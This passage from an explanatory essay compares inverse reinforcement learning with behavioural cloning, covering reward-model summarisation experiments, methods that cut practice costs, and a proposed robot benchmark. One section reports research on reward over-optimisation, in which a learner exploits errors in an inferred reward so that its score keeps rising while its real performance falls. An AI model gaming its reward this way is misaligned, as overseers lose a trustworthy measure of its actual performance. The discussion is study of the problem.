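They investigated why by training language models to summarise Reddit posts using people's comparisons of summaries, which counts as IRL only in the wide sense. One model learned directly from the comparisons. For the other, the team first fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, starting from the same network. The language model then generated 25 summaries of each post and trained on the ones the reward model ranked best and worst. The team used the same algorithm to train both language models. GPT-4o chose the reward-based model's summaries 10 to 12 percentage points more often, across a range of data sizes.

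Their explanation is that neural networks tend to need less data to learn simple rules than complicated ones. In a maze, for example, a simple reward only has to recognise the exit and collisions with walls, while a policy has to give the right direction at every square. If the true reward is simple, the reward model can learn it from limited data. Reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that are best under some simple reward, while direct training searches all policies.

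If the explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging an output is as hard as producing it. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. In the first, the task was to write a two-word summary, and learning a reward first improved the result by at most about one percentage point. In the second, they scored each summary by how many words it shared, in order, with a reference summary. A judge would need to know the reference summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it out. Learning a reward first gave no improvement in this test.

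Two correct predictions are good support for the explanation, but both come from summarisation with one family of language models. The researchers say only that they found less evidence against it than against the alternatives. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) supports a similar conclusion for demonstrations. It proves that inferring a reward can require fewer demonstrations than cloning when the set of possible rewards is small and the learner can practise.

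The explanation also implies that the benefit would disappear with unlimited data, because direct training would then find the right policy too. Swamy and colleagues saw no sign of the gap closing as they increased the data to the full set of comparisons, so closing it for summarisation may take much more data.

### The cost of practice

IRL's repeated planning takes even more work when the learner has to discover the effects of its actions through practice. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that, in the worst case, the number of practice steps grows exponentially with the length of the task. With two actions and 100 steps, there are about 10³⁰ possible sequences, so finding the right one by trial and error could take far too long to be practical.

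The demonstrations already show where a good sequence goes, so the team's remedy is to start practice from situations the expert reached. One version trains the last step first, then the step before it, and so on back to the start. The number of practice steps then grows only as a power of the task's length. But the learner doesn't practise reaching those situations by itself, so its errors can again grow with the square of T. The team therefore mixed these starts with ordinary ones in a method called FILTER, which learned more efficiently than standard IRL on simulated control tasks.

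A simulator can place a robot in any situation, but a laboratory can't easily put a real robot back in the middle of a fall. Ren, Swamy and Wu (2024), in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by mixing the expert's recorded steps into the data from the learner's own practice. This steers the learner towards good situations without restarting it there. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) does the same and also uses the expert's recorded next action to estimate how valuable a situation is. SAILOR needs less practice because it tries out most movements in its world model. A more conventional IRL method did worse than SAILOR even with five times as much practice. But training SAILOR for 500,000 steps took 36 hours on one graphics processor.

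These improvements reduce the amount of practice needed but don't make it safe. A language model can write a bad answer during training without hurting anyone, but a car can't be allowed to learn from collisions on public roads. Motional's planners avoid such practice because they only rank trajectories that conventional software proposes.

### When the reward itself is wrong

Over-optimisation is a risk that cloning doesn't have. A learner that pursues an inferred reward hard enough will eventually find situations where the reward is too high, and its real performance then falls while its score keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this in language models. A large reward model stood in for human judges, so the researchers always knew the true score, and smaller reward models learned from its judgements. They then chose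 the best of many answers according to a smaller model. The improvement in the true score followed this curve:

improvement = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model would normally write, and α and β depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with log d in place of the d inside the brackets. Larger reward models allowed more improvement before the decline.

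Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) later found in *Helping or Herding?* that combining several reward models reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Jain and colleagues let SAILOR's planner consider up to about 2,000 changes, eight times as many as in training, and its success rate did not fall. This is encouraging, but SAILOR only corrects a cloned plan, which probably limits how much a mistaken reward can change its behaviour. A planner with more freedom might still exploit errors in the reward.

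Most IRL methods also offer some protection against errors in the reward, because they keep updating it during training. If the learner exploits an error, its behaviour stops resembling the expert's, and the next update lowers the reward for that behaviour. A fixed reward isn't corrected in this way, which may explain why Bou and colleagues got repetitive abstracts with a fixed judge. The protection ends when the updates stop, so a robot that keeps optimising a fixed reward after its release doesn't have it.

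### Choosing between them

Cloning is the better choice when demonstrations are plentiful and varied, when mistakes are easy to reverse, or when practice would be dangerous. It also makes sense when a good result is as hard to recognise as to produce. Inferring a reward can help most on long tasks with few demonstrations, where practice is easy and the goal is simple but nobody has managed to write it down. A reward may also be worth inferring for use in a changed environment, although results on transfer show that this usually requires demonstrations from more than one environment.

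These conditions don't settle what will happen with much larger models and datasets, because the clearest comparisons so far involve small simulated tasks. A better test would start from one large robot model that has already learned from many kinds of recordings, and try several ways of improving it on household work:

- cloning from additional demonstrations;
- cloning with expert corrections, as in DAgger;
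- practice with a reward inferred from the demonstrations;
- practice with a general model that scores progress from video.

Researchers should give each method the same total budget for people's time, robot time and computing. Judges who don't know which method trained each robot should rate its work in unfamiliar homes, including how carefully it handles things. The researchers should then repeat the test with budgets ten and a hundred times larger. If cloning caught up as the budget grew, IRL would mainly be a way to reduce the number of demonstrations needed. If the inferred reward kept its lead over cloning but did no better than the general progress model, the benefit would come from practice, and developers could get it without IRL.
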